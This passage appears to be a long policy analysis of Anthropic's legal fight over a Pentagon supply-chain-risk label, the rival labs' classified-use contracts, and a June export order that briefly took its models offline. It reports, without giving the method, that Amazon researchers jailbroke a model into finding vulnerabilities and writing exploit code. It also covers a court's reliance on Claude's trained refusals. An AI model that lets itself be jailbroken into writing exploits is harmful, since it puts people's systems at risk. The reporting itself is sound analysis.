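Anthropic didn't win every claim. It argued that Trump had no power to issue the directive, whatever his motive. Lin rejected this because the company had mentioned a few procurement statutes only in passing and hadn't shown that the president clearly lacked constitutional authority. A similar order given without the insults and with proper notice might therefore have a better chance in court.

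Anthropic also lost its claim that the departments of Health, Commerce and Veterans Affairs, the Securities and Exchange Commission and NASA had exceeded their legal powers by cutting it off, because the record didn't show that they had made final decisions. Those agencies still lost on free speech and due process. Four other bodies, including the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve's board, won on every claim because there was no evidence that they had carried out the directive.

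Lin cancelled the boycott and the Section 3252 designation and ruled that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction. She refused to delay it for even a week, but said that agencies could still end their contracts with the company lawfully.

### The D.C. Circuit's September decision

The Washington judges had expressed doubts at oral argument on May 19. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of maliciousness, despite Michael's best efforts. Katsas was more worried about the future, and said it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current Claude or the version the Pentagon would need in three months, because the new one would be totally different.

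Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". The government had conceded in San Francisco that this is true of every lab's models, so the Pentagon needed another reason to single out Anthropic. Katsas found one in the company's own restrictions.

On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Katsas wrote for himself and Rao that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk covered by Section 4713. He relied on the refusals Anthropic trains into Claude, which had sometimes hindered government users, and on the dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in the overseas operation.

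Anthropic's safety work became evidence against the company when Katsas quoted Amodei on giving Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". A bank may find that description reassuring, but an officer who wants a tool that obeys lawful orders may find it less so.

However, a refusal built into the model is different from a limit in a contract. Claude may refuse to help someone make a chemical weapon. Anthropic's Pentagon contracts prohibited mass surveillance, but no technical measure enforced that rule. Katsas drew on both kinds of limit. He has a fair point that both could leave a commander unsure what Claude will do, but only the built-in refusals affect how the product works, and testers can look only for those.

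The definition in Section 4713 can be read in two ways. Anyone who trains a model to refuse requests "manipulates" it in the everyday sense of controlling it. But the word comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, so it may cover only similarly underhand acts. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. He accepts that such history can't settle a case on its own. It is still useful when a word has both a harmless and a sinister meaning.

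Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. He held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic its decision and reasons, then given it a fair chance to contest them. Lin had thought that the company needed that chance before the Pentagon acted under Section 3252. She relied partly on an August 18 D.C. Circuit ruling about Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had labelled a military company. That ruling required notice before the label unless the government showed a particular need for speed. Section 4713 has its own exception for urgent cases, but a statutory exception doesn't automatically satisfy the Constitution, and Michael was still negotiating with Anthropic on the morning of March 4.

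On free speech, Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. That answers the suspicion that the Pentagon was continuing David Sacks's quarrel with the company, but it doesn't by itself answer Lin's main point that officials had punished Anthropic for airing the contract dispute in public.

Henderson dissented. A case summary by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition of a supply chain risk. This is almost certainly an error for "did not", since the view as written would have been a reason to join the majority. Her remarks in May suggest that she expected the Pentagon to show some malice on Anthropic's part, a requirement that would make the definition much narrower.

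### Can both rulings stand?

The two courts reviewed different decisions. Lin couldn't rule on the Section 4713 designation, and the D.C. Circuit couldn't rule in its case on the directive, the boycott or the Section 3252 designation. Neither court had to follow the other, because a trial court in San Francisco is bound by the rulings of the Ninth Circuit.

The statutes explain some of the disagreement. Someone could consistently hold that Anthropic isn't an "adversary" who might subvert a weapons system but is a "person" whose restrictions might interfere with one. They could also consistently hold that the Pentagon may exclude a supplier from its own systems for refusing a contract term, but that Trump and Hegseth may not punish that supplier everywhere else.

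The courts' findings about motive are harder to reconcile. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's stated reasons under Section 4713 came largely from a memo by Under Secretary Michael. Lin also considered that memo when she found that the Section 3252 designation was retaliation. Hegseth signed both designations on March 3. He could have had different motives for each, but neither court has offered a good reason to think so.

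In early December 2026 the combined effect is this:

- **Civilian agencies** may use Claude. Those that lost in San Francisco may not carry out Trump's directive, though they can still choose another product for ordinary reasons.
- **Military contractors** may do business with Anthropic outside their Pentagon work. The caterer who uses Claude for weddings has nothing to fear from Hegseth's post.
- **The Pentagon** still excludes Anthropic as a contractor and subcontractor under Section 4713, so the company that writes missile software has to keep Claude out of that work.

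Lin's decision on Section 3252 therefore helped Anthropic little at the Pentagon itself, where the other designation has much the same effect. Her rulings on the directive and the boycott helped the company more, because those measures had threatened far more of its business.

### The best case for each side

Fifteen sets of supporters filed briefs for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and one person filed for the Pentagon. Anthropic's supporters included former service secretaries, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google. The ACLU (2026) filed jointly with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the libertarian Cato Institute joined another brief. The number of briefs doesn't decide the case, but the range of supporters shows that the worry extends beyond Anthropic's usual allies.

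The Pentagon's only supporter, Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, agreed with Lin that officials can't end judicial review just by invoking national security, but stressed that the military depends on its suppliers. Conservative commentators welcomed the later ruling on similar grounds. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, Eastman (2026) read the ruling as confirming that the Pentagon needn't rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

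That alone would justify cancelling a contract, and Anthropic had offered to accept cancellation. The Pentagon's best argument for a designation is that it could stop buying from Anthropic and still depend on it, because Claude can reach a military system inside another company's software. Lin objected that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memo, and that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred. But the rule she cited exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, and many contractors presumably use Claude in that form. The Pentagon could have written its own ban on Claude into each contract, though this would have been slower.

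Making retaliation too easy to prove is also dangerous. If a company could turn any failed negotiation into a First Amendment case by giving an interview, officials would struggle to drop a supplier that talked to the press. Lin's test guards against this by letting the government show that it would have acted anyway, but officials will find that harder to show if they also attack the company on social media.

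Anthropic's best argument is that the Pentagon's reading of the law would set no clear limit on the Pentagon's power. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests, and every supplier argues about terms. If restrictions that a company states openly can make it a supply chain risk, then a designation depends mostly on whether officials trust the company. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation argued that the Pentagon's reading ignores the plain meaning of Section 4713 and leaves the law without an "intelligible principle", the minimum guidance that Congress must give when it hands power to an agency. The Supreme Court rarely strikes down a law on that ground, but judges may still prefer a narrower reading that avoids the problem.

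Trade associations for other technology companies made a more practical complaint in the San Francisco case. They said their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude, and feared similar treatment without any findings or process. TechNet (2026) and three other trade associations, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), also filed a brief for Anthropic in Washington. After the September decision, CCIA warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling had widened the meaning of a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of where they stood.

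The majority could reply that an agency head must find that exclusion is necessary and that nothing less intrusive would work. This requirement is a safeguard only if courts check whether the official considered the alternatives. Lin checked and found that the official's discussion of them was boilerplate.

The Pentagon has the better argument on whether it may keep Claude out of its own systems because of Anthropic's limits, but Anthropic has the better one on whether the government should have called it a potential saboteur to do so. The Pentagon had ordinary ways to end the relationship, but Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, observed that it had used a rarely invoked security law instead.

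### Where the cases stand in December 2026

*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic was still weighing its options on the day it lost. On October 13 it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which requires a majority vote of the court's active judges. The court appears not to have decided by early December. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, and appeals courts deny most such requests, but Henderson's dissent and the tension with the Hesai decision give the judges better reason than usual to grant this one.

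If the judges agree to reconsider the case, they will normally set aside the September judgment in the meantime. The designation would remain in force unless they also suspended it, which the panel refused to do in April.

In the California case, the Ninth Circuit paused the government's appeal of the March injunction, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled yet on either that injunction or Lin's final judgment. If it agrees with Lin about the government's motive and the full D.C. Circuit agrees with Katsas, the Supreme Court would have good reason to settle the matter.

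## What did the companies that accepted the terms receive?

The two courts had to infer Hegseth's motive from what officials wrote about Anthropic alone. Its rivals provide another kind of evidence, because the Pentagon made the same demand of several of them in the same months. Those that agreed gained access to the military's classified networks. The Pentagon hasn't said what it pays them, and their terms vary more than the phrase "all lawful uses" suggests.

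Anthropic's rivals were already Pentagon suppliers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with major labs including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Reuters. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, so it was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15 per cent of the $65 billion that the company's annualised revenue had reached by August 2026. The money from these contracts therefore does little to explain how any of the companies behaved.

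By February 2026 the military was using ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on its unclassified systems. Axios' *Exclusive: Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that their makers had agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users. Claude was still the only model on the classified networks, and an official conceded that the others were "just behind" in specialised government work. The rivals therefore had a chance to take over Anthropic's most sensitive work.

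xAI signed first. On February 23 a defense official confirmed to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) that the company had agreed to let the military use Grok there. It accepted "all lawful use", and no exceptions have come to light. The Pentagon had also gone back to OpenAI "with a new sense of urgency", but a source said the two were "not close" to a deal.

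### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day Trump banned Anthropic, and published the main clauses the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract lets the Pentagon use the company's models "for all lawful purposes", a permission Anthropic had refused to give. OpenAI nevertheless claimed to have protected three red lines, which were that its models would not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

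**Weapons.** The Pentagon may not use the model to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This limit goes no further than the rules the Pentagon already has to follow. In a July letter to Hegseth, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. The department's own directive of January 2023 requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can rewrite it.

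OpenAI answers that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so the Pentagon couldn't loosen the limit by changing them. However, the wording OpenAI published cites a dated version of the directive only in the sentence about testing weapons, not in the one about human control. Another part of the contract may settle this, but OpenAI hasn't published the full text.

OpenAI has better protection in how it supplies the model. It offers its models only through the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a computer inside a drone. It also runs and can update its own filters, and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government. A weapon that has to work without a connection can't use such a model, but one with a reliable connection could in principle take instructions from a distant data centre. OpenAI's confidence that this "cannot happen" therefore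 also depends on its filters and staff.

The first version of OpenAI's agreement barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. That wording seemed to allow monitoring with a few constraints, or analysis of data bought from commercial brokers. The Intercept (2026) reported that, after widespread criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had quickly negotiated stricter terms.

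Under the March 2 amendment, the model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The ban covers deliberate tracking with commercially bought personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

Suppose the Pentagon buys location records from a million phones. An analyst would not be allowed to ask the model to track a named American journalist, because that would be deliberate. But the analyst might ask which phones were near a port when a foreign spy visited it. To answer, the model would have to process the movements of thousands of Americans whom nobody set out to watch. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" probably allow this. Warren asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon's AI contracts permit such incidental surveillance.

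### Was it the deal Anthropic couldn't get?

Anthropic wanted a written ban on mass surveillance of Americans, and OpenAI got something close to one. The clause on purchased data also addressed part of Anthropic's concern that AI lets agencies do new things with information they may lawfully hold. The amendment is dated March 2, the same day Emil Michael finished his memo on the risk from Anthropic.

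The two companies were much further apart on weapons. Anthropic wanted to keep Claude out of lethal autonomous warfare even if Pentagon policy allowed it, while OpenAI's clause adds little to what that policy already requires.

OpenAI's limits were also easier for Hegseth to accept because they mostly restated the law and the department's own rules. OpenAI wrote that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. Hegseth could put that in a contract without admitting that a company had overruled him.

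OpenAI says its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* describes the suspicion that OpenAI's safeguards must be weaker, because Hegseth would never have given OpenAI what he had just refused Anthropic. Both could be right, since OpenAI accepted looser limits than Anthropic's but kept some control over the system, whereas Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its limits.

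OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab, and said it didn't know why Anthropic couldn't reach this deal. Anthropic was still exchanging drafts with Michael on March 4, so it may have been about to reach the same deal.

### Google, and the agreements of May

Google amended an existing contract on April 27 to let the Pentagon connect its classified software to Google's models, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). More than 580 employees had asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. They argued that rejecting all classified work was the only way Google could guarantee its models wouldn't contribute to harm.

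Google's deal allows the Pentagon to use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* quotes a clause saying the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's contract. The oversight condition may also apply to both uses, in which case the clause would allow domestic mass surveillance with appropriate human oversight.

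eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* reported that Google's Pentagon contract gives the company no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, whereas OpenAI keeps full discretion over its own. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly dismissed the contract's limits as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

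On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" of their technology on its secret and most highly classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still working out contract details (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks*, 2026). The announcement gave no prices.

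Michael said that day that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and that this partner hadn't wanted to work with the Pentagon in the way the Pentagon wanted. The first point is sensible and would have justified adding suppliers even if Anthropic had agreed to everything. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials also hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to give way.

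Reflection stands out on the list as a start-up, backed by Nvidia, that still hadn't released a model to the public when Warren wrote her letter in July. She asked why the Pentagon had chosen it, and whether any official had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives. Her letter contains no evidence that anyone had. She also asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, and whether any had received wording that the Pentagon didn't offer Anthropic. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have answered publicly.

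Meta isn't on the list. Axios had described Anthropic as the only major lab without a Pentagon deal, but any terms Meta has for classified work aren't public.

### Donations and public conduct

Several of these companies, or the people who run them, have given money to Trump's causes. Meta gave $1 million to his second inauguration, and Altman planned to give the same amount personally, according to Fortune (2024).

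OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave far more. He and his wife, Anna, donated $25 million in September 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Trump, according to the Brennan Center for Justice. Bloomberg's *Schwarzman, OpenAI's Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) put the fund's total for that half-year at $102 million, about a quarter of which came from the Brockmans. Brockman sees himself as apolitical, according to Gizmodo, and told Wired that the most important thing was to get AI right and make it benefit everyone. The donation was personal and did not come from OpenAI, but an official inclined to reward it might not make that distinction.

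Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are on the White House's list of donors to Trump's $300 million ballroom (Maher, Tapper and Jaramillo, *White House releases list of donors for Trump's multi-million-dollar ballroom*). CNN found in court documents that Google gave at least $22 million as part of a settlement with Trump, who had sued after YouTube banned him in 2021, so that payment reflects the lawsuit more than Google's support for the ballroom.

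The list is also incomplete, so a company missing from it may still have donated. Fortune (2026) reports that the funding agreement lets certain donors stay anonymous. This Is Tucson noted that the list omits Nvidia, even though Nvidia's chief executive has talked publicly about the company's gift.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump and other Republicans in 2024, while Anthropic's chief executive says the company has given Trump nothing.

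| Company | Terms for classified work | Known limits | Access or value gained | Money and public conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | "All lawful use", confirmed February 23 | None made public | Classified access; included in SpaceX's May agreement | Musk helped elect Trump, then fell out with him in 2025 |
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes", February 27; amended March 2 | No intentional domestic surveillance; human control of weapons where law or policy requires it; keeps its own filters | Up to $200 million from 2025; classified access | $25 million from the Brockmans; opposed the label on Anthropic |
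| Google | "Any lawful government purpose", April 27 | "Should not" wording on surveillance and weapons; adjusts filters on request | Up to $200 million from 2025; classified access | Ballroom donor; large investor in Anthropic |
| Microsoft | "Lawful operational use", May 1 | None made public | Classified access; price unknown | Ballroom donor; kept selling Claude |
| Meta | Not in the May announcement | Unknown | Seat for Zuckerberg on the science council | $1 million for the inauguration; ballroom donor |
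| Anthropic | Refused "all lawful uses", February 26 | Wanted to keep bans on two uses | Up to $200 million from 2025; then the ban and the designation | No known gifts to Trump; criticised the demand in public |

### Did Anthropic lose out because of its contract terms?

When the Pentagon announced the designation, a senior official justified it by telling Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the military wouldn't let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses.

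This account explains the timing well. Anthropic had supported state regulation and quarrelled with David Sacks, but it kept its federal contracts until it refused the clause. All the labs known to have accepted the clause got onto the classified networks. The account doesn't explain why the Pentagon gave OpenAI a written limit on surveillance while preparing to label Anthropic a danger, or why it didn't simply end Anthropic's contract.

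Bargaining power may explain why Google got weaker limits than OpenAI. In late February the Pentagon was about to lose the model it relied on and needed replacements quickly, so OpenAI could ask for more. By late April, when Google got its terms, the Pentagon already had OpenAI and xAI as suppliers. Google had also donated to the ballroom by then, but the donation doesn't seem to have bought it generous terms. Google may not have asked for stricter limits, though, and only the drafts would show whether it did.

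### Or because it complained in public?

Judge Lin thought this was an important part of the answer, and the other companies' experience partly supports her. In February Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones. The Next Web reports that an internal ethics review led to the decision, but Google told the government that it lacked resources. It suffered no known penalty. But Google might have avoided a penalty even if it had given the real reason, because leaving a contest is a much smaller matter than restricting a system already in use.

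Other companies openly disagreed with the Pentagon and were also not punished. OpenAI wrote on February 28 that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, and had a better contract two days later. Microsoft announced that its lawyers saw no obstacle to selling Claude to customers other than the Pentagon, despite Hegseth's boycott. Google was investing up to $40 billion in Anthropic. All three companies appeared in the May announcement.

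Officials evidently tolerated some public disagreement from companies that supplied what they wanted, but they were much less tolerant of Anthropic, which was refusing their terms and telling newspapers why.

### Or because it hadn't supported Trump?

Amodei himself gave this explanation in a message to Anthropic's staff on February 27, within hours of the ban. The Information's *TITV Breaking News* (2026) obtained the message and published it on March 4. In a passage quoted by Newcomer, he wrote that the "real reasons" the administration disliked Anthropic were that it hadn't donated to Trump or offered "dictator-style praise". He wrote that OpenAI and Brockman had donated and that Altman had offered such praise. He also mentioned Anthropic's support for AI regulation and called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

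In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised the next day for the message's tone. He said he had written it on a difficult day, that it was out of date, and that it didn't reflect his "careful or considered views". He didn't say which of its claims he no longer believed. In what Fortune (2026) took to be a reply, Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power.

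The message may have spoiled a settlement. On the morning of March 4, Michael had written that a deal was "very close," and Semafor reports that the White House was looking for a way to calm the dispute until the message leaked that day. The message can't have caused the designation, which Hegseth signed on March 3. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California saw nothing to suggest that officials knew about the message by then.

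The message is weak evidence of the government's motives, because Amodei was angry and guessing about people who had just tried to cut off much of his business. But his guess had some basis. Trump had called Anthropic "radical left" that afternoon, and Hegseth had promised the military "a better and more patriotic service", remarks that have little to do with whether Claude can safely guide a missile.

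The timing counts against his claim. Anthropic was no more generous to Trump in July 2025, yet the Pentagon awarded it up to $200 million that month. Musk's case is even harder to reconcile with the claim. He attacked Trump in public in June 2025, and Trump threatened to cancel his companies' government contracts. But the following month, xAI was among the labs that won agreements with the Pentagon. Musk's earlier spending may have protected him, or the Pentagon may have wanted to use Grok.

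Donations, if they help at all, have not reliably protected companies from the administration. Outside AI, Comcast gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural committee and contributed to the ballroom, yet the administration kept attacking its news channels, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Despite Brockman's donations, OpenAI still needed government approval for some of its early-access customers, as Anthropic did.

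### How much can six companies prove?

The table is only weak evidence of why officials singled out one company. If they had picked one of the six at random, they would have had a one-in-six chance of picking the only company with no known gift to Trump, and the same chance of picking the only one that publicly refused the clause. Researchers usually want odds of less than one in twenty before they rule out luck, and here they would be choosing the explanation after seeing the result.

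A bigger problem is that Anthropic differs from the other companies in all three ways, so a dozen more companies like Microsoft wouldn't help separate the explanations. A major donor that publicly refused the clause would help, as would a lab that refused it and said nothing, but no example of either is known. Meta somewhat resembles the quiet lab, but nobody has reported that the Pentagon asked it for anything.

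On the evidence so far, the refusal best explains why the government acted when it did, and the public quarrel helps explain why it went so far. The evidence that political support mattered is weaker, because Michael's memo complains about the press but nobody has produced an official document that mentions donations. If the Pentagon released the contracts and the drafts it exchanged with Anthropic, as Warren's questions would partly require, anyone could check whether it had punished one lab for insisting on contract language it was willing to give another.

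## Why did the White House soften toward Anthropic while the Pentagon did not?

By May 2026 Anthropic's rivals had signed the Pentagon's terms and gained classified access. Anthropic had not signed, but it was talking regularly with the White House again. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its two best models offline, but by September the commerce secretary was saying he trusted the company. The Pentagon kept its label on Anthropic throughout and moved its work to other suppliers.

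### How Mythos reopened the conversation

In April Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems first. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, worried about what such a model could do to the financial sector. Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, was receptive to his concerns and helped reopen communication with the company, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

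Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 30, 2026) that it had worked closely with the government for the past ten weeks on what became Trump's June 2 order on testing new models. The work therefore began around April 21, less than two months after Trump's ban. Judge Lin's March injunction had made this easier by letting civilian officials work with Anthropic without anyone having to reverse the policy.

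Fear probably mattered as much as need at this stage. Bessent wanted to know what Anthropic's model could do to a bank, whatever he thought of the company, and Anthropic was best placed to show him.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic released its next model in two versions on June 9. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5, for general use, was the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards. A company source told Axios that the government had worked on testing Fable before the release and had explicitly approved it.

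Two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, warned Bessent about a jailbreak of Fable. Researchers at Amazon, which is a partner of Anthropic and an investor in it, had used the jailbreak to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one.

On June 12 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, phoned Dario Amodei at Trump's direction and told him to expect a letter, which arrived at about 5:30 p.m. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could let any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Amodei realised that the models would have to go offline and called Lutnick back that night, and Lutnick said that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Users lost access to Fable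 by about 10 p.m.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has since said Anthropic refused to pull back the model. Anthropic's source said the company immediately asked what the threat was so that it could fix it, but officials gave no details. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic kept the model available while it asked for evidence.

Anthropic played down the danger, writing that Amazon's technique had produced only routine defensive work and that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the exploit code. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Other security experts wrote to the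 administration that leading rival models had the same weakness.

The government's position is more reasonable than those criticisms suggest. Fable's safeguards restrict a far more capable model than the others on Anthropic's list, so a small gap in them matters more, and someone might refine a technique that so far gets only harmless answers. An official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but it hasn't published them. The public evidence better supports demanding a quick repair than switching off the product worldwide.

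### An export rule used as a product recall

Export law mostly governs what leaves the country, but it also covers "deemed exports", in which an American company shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States. Under the June order, a French engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office would have needed a licence to use a model she had helped build.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce sends such letters fairly regularly about chip sales to China, but that this one was unprecedented in its breadth.

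The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as legal grounds. The act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation on products that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

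Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives the worry about foreign spies a factual basis, but it found the rest of the order novel:

- Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
- Three of the department's own advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treat remote use of cloud software as something other than an export. They were still on its website in June.
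- Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have the power.

The regulation is also an odd basis for excluding Canadians, because it concerns Chinese and Russian spies. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada soon sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

### How Anthropic got its models back

On June 18, six days after the order, Trump gave an interview to Marc Caputo of Axios, which published it the next day. He said of Anthropic, "I think they behaved very responsibly to our request," according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *Marc Caputo Interviews Donald Trump for The Axios Show* (2026). Caputo asked whether the company or Amodei was a threat to national security. "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe," Trump said. He had been with Amodei at the G7 summit the day before the interview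 and called him a nice, smart guy.

Trump also said that "a competitor and a part owner" had "turned Anthropic in". He presumably meant Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also builds its own AI models. It is fair to question Amazon's motives, though an investor also loses money when its company's best product disappears.

Trump said this while both models were still offline. He was praising Anthropic for how it had obeyed, and he reminded it of the penalty for disobeying: "People get put in prison immediately for that."

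Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and co-founder Tom Brown went through the models' behaviour line by line with government specialists. Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency (NSA) asked for further fixes. The company then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

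On June 26 Lutnick let a limited set of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30. He addressed that letter to Brown, not Amodei, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

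In return, Anthropic promised government testers expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also promised to warn officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, lend staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary standard for all labs. None of these promises concerns autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, the subjects of its dispute with the Pentagon. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

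### OpenAI faced the same demand

On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It wrote that it didn't believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". OpenAI faced this delay despite its Pentagon agreement and its president's donation, which counts against some people's suspicion, reported by Just Security, that the administration had singled out Anthropic in June because of the February dispute.

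The White House approvals that CNBC reported in July covered partners in Anthropic's Glasswing and in OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. According to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026), the approvals ran through a government programme called Gold Eagle. The labs had previously made the approval decisions themselves.

The White House called the arrangement voluntary, and OpenAI received no public export order. But OpenAI agreed to its limited release two weeks after Anthropic had lost its best product in a single evening, and it could see that refusing might have similar consequences.

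There is a reasonable case for government involvement. If a model can help someone break into a bank, it matters which organisations get it first, and officials may know things about foreign spies or weak power grids that a lab doesn't. Choosing those organisations without published criteria is much harder to defend, because a company that officials leave off the list can't tell whether they had a security concern or just preferred a competitor.

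Both labs asked for a settled process. Anthropic's position was awkward because Amodei had argued in June that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases. Lutnick had in effect used such a power, but without the protections Anthropic wanted. The company complained that his decision didn't follow a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Lutnick and Michael disagree in public

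At a G20 meeting in North Carolina in early September, Axios asked Lutnick whether he trusted Amodei. "We trust Anthropic," he said. "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." Axios published the interview on September 2 (Curi, 2026, *Lutnick: Anthropic is "back on the right side" with Trump administration*). The same day, Lutnick introduced Brown to a room of ministers. Brown told them, "I really love Trump's post from earlier this week", referring to a post in which the president had defended data centres.

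Michael replied on X on September 3 that "Anthropic is still a designated Supply Chain Risk" both at the Pentagon and for its contractors, Curi reported.

Lutnick's answer was inconvenient for the government's lawyers, who had told Judge Lin that a lack of trust set Anthropic apart from other labs. But Lutnick and Michael may have meant different things by trust. Lutnick wanted to know whether Anthropic would cooperate when the government found a dangerous flaw. Michael cared about whether a commander could use Claude for anything the law allows, and Anthropic hadn't changed its position on that.

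By then the Pentagon was close to finishing its move away from Anthropic. Michael said that 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had already moved, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). A day later, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest would soon follow. The Pentagon was running slightly late, since its 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed at the start of September.

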